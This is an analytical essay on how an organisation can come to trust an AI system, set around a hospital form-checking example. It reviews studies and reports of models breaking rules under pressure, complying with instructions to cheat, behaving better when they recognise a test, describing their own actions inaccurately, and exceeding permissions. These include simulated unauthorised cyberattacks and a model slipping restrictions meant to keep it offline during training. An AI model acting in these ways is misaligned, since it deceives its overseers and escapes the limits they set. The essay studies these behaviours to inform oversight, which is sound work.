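Few tests put people and models in the same situation. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, March 2026) does so with 1,200 business dilemmas in which a rule conflicts with a company's goals. For example, a large customer will leave unless the company builds a feature for it, but company policy forbids custom features. The respondent can follow the rule, break it or refer the decision to a superior. Most versions add a reason to break the rule, such as sympathy for the customer, a private word from an executive or the respondent's own bonus.

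Without added pressure, people followed the rule 71.8% of the time and broke it 10.9% of the time. Under pressure, they followed it 42.0% to 52.0% of the time, depending on the kind of pressure. They broke it most often (33.4%) when superiors or colleagues encouraged them to, and 20.1% of the time when they stood to gain personally.

GPT-5 also followed the rule less often under pressure, but mainly because it referred more decisions to a superior. The share it referred rose from 31.3% without added pressure to between 54.0% and 72.0% with it. When breaking the rule offered personal gain, the leading models GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke it in only 0.6% to 4.0% of cases. Smaller models varied widely. Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 broke the rule in 68% to 76% of cases even without pressure, while GPT-4.1-mini referred 79.8% of decisions to a superior.

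The human answers were hypothetical, and people are poor at predicting how they will act under pressure, so workers facing a real executive might break the rule more often than these respondents said they would. Breaking it wasn't always wrong, because the researchers deliberately wrote rules that didn't fit every situation, and people disagreed widely about what to do.

Asking a superior is often sensible, but it would be a poor habit for the hospital's system if the superior were the surgeon, because the system would be leaving the decision to the person it was supposed to check. Gemma 3 did something similar in one of the business dilemmas when it treated an executive's private instruction as a sign that senior management had already approved the exception.

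*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, September 2025) compared people and language models that received dishonest instructions. In the experiments, people earned more money for reporting higher rolls of a die that nobody else saw. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for reporting the rolls on their behalf, and human participants and four language models then carried them out.

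Both the people and the models usually followed instructions to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, about half of the people refused, although they were paid to comply, while the models overwhelmingly complied. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models have since replaced all four. Adding warnings against cheating reduced compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective warning was a forceful prohibition that named the task, but it is hard to write one for every task a general-purpose system might do.

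This seems to conflict with *GAIN*, in which leading models were more scrupulous than people. The models in *GAIN* were mostly newer, but the tests also differed. In *GAIN*, a model had a rule to follow and could ask someone, whereas in the die-rolling experiment the instruction was to cheat. A model that a bonus barely influences may still give too much weight to an instruction. A surgeon's typed order may therefore be a more serious test for the form checker than anything resembling a bribe.

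People can also get a machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to. In other experiments by Köbis and colleagues, 95% of participants reported their own die rolls honestly. When participants delegated the reports to a machine by setting a dial between accuracy and profit, only about 15% chose full accuracy. Similarly, a hospital manager might set a form checker to "minimise delays" even if they would never tell a nurse to overlook a mismatched form.

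### When the model recognises the test

AI systems can sometimes tell that they are being tested, as can applicants who face an actor instead of a real surgeon. This evaluation awareness makes the results of all these tests harder to interpret.

Järviniemi and colleagues examined the reasoning that some models write out before they act, looking for signs that the models recognised a test. Among the models they could check, Claude's 4.5 generation most often wrote, without prompting, that the situation looked like a test. Threats and conflicts of goals made such remarks more likely, but by less than the researchers had expected, at most about doubling the odds. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so these remarks probably understate how often models recognise tests.

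Suppose a system breaks the rule in 1% of cases when it recognises a test and in 10% of cases otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 2.8%:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

The hospital would then see a rate of 10% in its operating theatres. But it can't assume that a model will behave worse in use than in tests, because a model that thinks a scenario is a game may do things in it that it wouldn't do to a real patient.

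Researchers can't easily use another test to find out whether a model behaves well only because someone is evaluating it. Petrova and Burden included conversations meant to check for this, and the models averaged 4.83 out of 5, but those conversations were evaluations too. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues took a more promising approach by using mundane, low-stakes tasks, which give a model fewer reasons to suspect a test. A hospital could go further by taking real forms from past operations, changing a few, and mixing them in with the system's ordinary work while a person checks every result.

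### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

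OpenAI pulled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra even though the model had become better at finishing complicated tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It was also less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is done. Jain said it was difficult to train a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permission. Persistence makes an agent useful, but it can also lead the agent to treat a limit as another obstacle to overcome.

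Some invented figures show how a more capable agent can be worth less. Suppose a finished task is worth US$100 and an unauthorised action costs US$1,000 on average. An older model finishes 80% of its tasks and oversteps in 1% of them, so it is worth US$70 per task. A newer one finishes 90% and oversteps in 4%, so it is worth only US$50:

0.9 × 100 − 0.04 × 1,000 = 50.

OpenAI's decision was a refusal to entrust in the ordinary sense. It withheld the job from a very able model because it doubted that the model would stay within its discretion. Accounts of the decision include no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI chose the right standard.

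OpenAI's decision to give up a planned product launch is also some evidence of goodwill, but it would be stronger evidence if the company had not been under heavy scrutiny at the time. Its agents had broken into outside systems during the summer, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. Under that pressure, a company that cared only about its reputation might have made the same choice.

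Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. In simulations, the model completed a kind of unauthorised cyberattack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. Sometimes GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was outside its permission and then took it anyway, for instance because it believed the action was harmless.

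AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation, so the figures don't show what a customer would see. But they match the pattern that Sehwag and colleagues found, in which a model knows a rule and breaks it.

### Which grounds for trusting people carry over

A hospital can learn little about an AI system from its manner or the values it expresses, although people judge one another partly by both. The developer chooses how friendly the system sounds and trains it to express good values, so a system that would give in to pressure from a surgeon can sound just as principled as one that wouldn't.

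Sacrifice is also hard to interpret. When a person turns down a bonus to keep a rule, the refusal is evidence of honesty because they gave up something they wanted. The same refusal by a model in a business dilemma is weaker evidence, because a bonus isn't known to matter to a model. Training may push a model strongly towards finishing tasks and following instructions, so a more informative test is whether it keeps a rule when that means leaving a task unfinished or disobeying someone.

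A model's written reasoning has no exact counterpart in people. If a system writes that an action is forbidden and then takes it, the hospital can read a thought that a nurse would probably keep to herself. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues chose not to base their scores on such reasoning, because it may not reflect what led the model to act. The hospital should treat incriminating reasoning as stronger evidence than innocent reasoning.

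Past conduct carries over best, and the hospital can collect far more of it from a machine. Suppose it sends the form checker 1,000 different versions of the surgeon's false message and the system never gives way. The hospital can then be about 95% confident that the system would give way to fewer than 0.3% of such messages, because if the true rate were 0.3%, a run of 1,000 successes would happen only about 5% of the time:

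0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

No hospital could learn that much about a nurse. But the calculation holds only if real surgeons' messages resemble the ones in the test and the system doesn't behave better because it recognises the test. A surgeon in a hurry will also keep looking for wording that works, which a test with a fixed list of messages doesn't reproduce.

Copies of a system also tend to share its weaknesses. If two officers each miss 5% of wrong operations, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same one only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If the hospital instead runs two copies of one program, the second may miss nearly everything the first misses. Models usually vary their answers slightly at random, so the copies won't always agree, but they are a poor check on each other. A surgeon who has learned to intimidate one nurse still has to start again with the next, but a false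 message that works in one hospital will probably work in every other hospital that uses the same system.

Watching a system at work helps only if someone can stop it in time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 a different OpenAI model got around restrictions meant to keep it offline during training. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later.

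An AI system's record can be a less reliable guide than a nurse's ten years of standing up to surgeons, because the supplier can replace the system with a new version overnight, and the old version's record is only weak evidence about the new one. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within what it was permitted to do. In *PropensityBench*, when there was no pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in 3.7% of tasks and its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so in 36.5%, but under pressure the newer model did slightly better than the older one.

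Stepwise delegation therefore has to start again with each new version. The hospital could require its supplier to announce every update, repeat the thousand messages before installing it, and have a nurse check every leg for the first few weeks. It should do much the same when it rewrites the system's instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that instructions were among the strongest influences on how models behaved, so adding a line about avoiding delays may invalidate a good record even if the model stays the same.
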